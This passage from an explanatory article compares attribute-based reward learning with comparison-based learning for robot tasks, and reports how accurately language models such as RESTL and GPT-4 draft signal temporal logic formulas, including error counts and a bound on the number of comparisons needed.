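Guan and colleagues call this the global method. In their local method, the reward instead favours a small change to the behaviour the user has just seen. They tested both against ordinary reward learning from comparisons, using 20 randomly chosen target behaviours per task. A trial succeeded if the attributes came close enough to the target within 500 answers. The ranges cover two ways of representing the attributes, and the answer counts are averages over successful trials.

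| Task | Global method: success, answers | Local method: success, answers | Comparisons: success, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 95–100%, 3–4 | 70–90%, 6–7 | 100%, 162 |
| Lifting with an arm | 100%, about 3 | 70–80%, 11–12 | 60%, 160 |
| Moving like a snake | 80–85%, 4–6 | 55–60%, 4–6 | 5%, – |
| Walking | 95–100%, about 4 | 90–95%, about 5 | 100%, 85 |

Using attributes reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of 20 or more in most cases. These counts exclude the 200 or so labelled clips, or pairs of clips for the local method, that developers must supply to teach two attributes. As with a template, that work can serve many users. The targets were random combinations of attribute strengths, so the experiment measures how quickly the program reaches a given behaviour, not how satisfied people are with it.

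Both methods failed more often near the extremes, such as very soft movement. In one case, raising the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62 didn't produce longer steps, and the search got stuck. The network that scores attributes was still accurate there, so the learned reward was mainly at fault.

A formula could use such an attribute as a predicate, for example in "always, if it is night, softness is above 5". This would let a designer state a rule about softness without defining softness, but a policy could exploit errors in the softness score. Guan and colleagues didn't test this combination.

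### Language models that draft formulas

Language models could reduce the work of writing a template. *RESTL* reports how closely STL formulas generated from two sets of plain-language descriptions match reference formulas. The percentages measure matches between individual tokens, such as operators, names and numbers, not the share of formulas that are correct.

| Model | STL-DivEn descriptions | DeepSTL descriptions |
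|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.3% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek | 47.9% | 25.4% |
| KGST, an earlier specialised method | 55.9% | 45.4% |
| RESTL | 68.4% | 59.9% |

This measure can be too harsh, because two differently written formulas can mean the same thing. It can also be too lenient, because a small error can change a formula's meaning. In one example, a signal had to stay below 0.3 for a period, but a fine-tuned model wrote "eventually" instead of "always". That one wrong operator allowed the signal to exceed the limit for most of the period. In another example, the model left out the condition that the car was in reverse gear.

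A manual check of 100 RESTL formulas found 6 errors in predicates, 15 in operators and 18 in numbers, plus 14 cases of redundancy. For KGST, the figures were 15, 27, 25 and 26. RESTL builds on an 8-billion-parameter language model, and the GPT-4 version in the table dates from early 2024. The leading models of late 2026 probably make fewer mistakes, so these error rates are probably upper estimates.

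A draft saves writing time, but someone still has to check it, and the capture-the-flag experiments showed how poorly people judge what a formula allows. A program could instead generate several drafts and use people's comparisons to choose between them. With 1,000 weight settings for a single template, the earlier bound for a perfect candidate required about 100 comparisons. Twenty templates with 1,000 settings each make 20,000 candidates, but the bound rises only to about 130:

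(ln 20,000 + ln 20) / 0.1 ≈ 129

This assumes that one of the drafts, with one of its weight settings, fits every answer. The comparisons would also have to include trajectories that the drafts evaluate differently. For example, if every car in the comparisons is in reverse gear, people's answers can't show that a draft has left out the reverse-gear condition.
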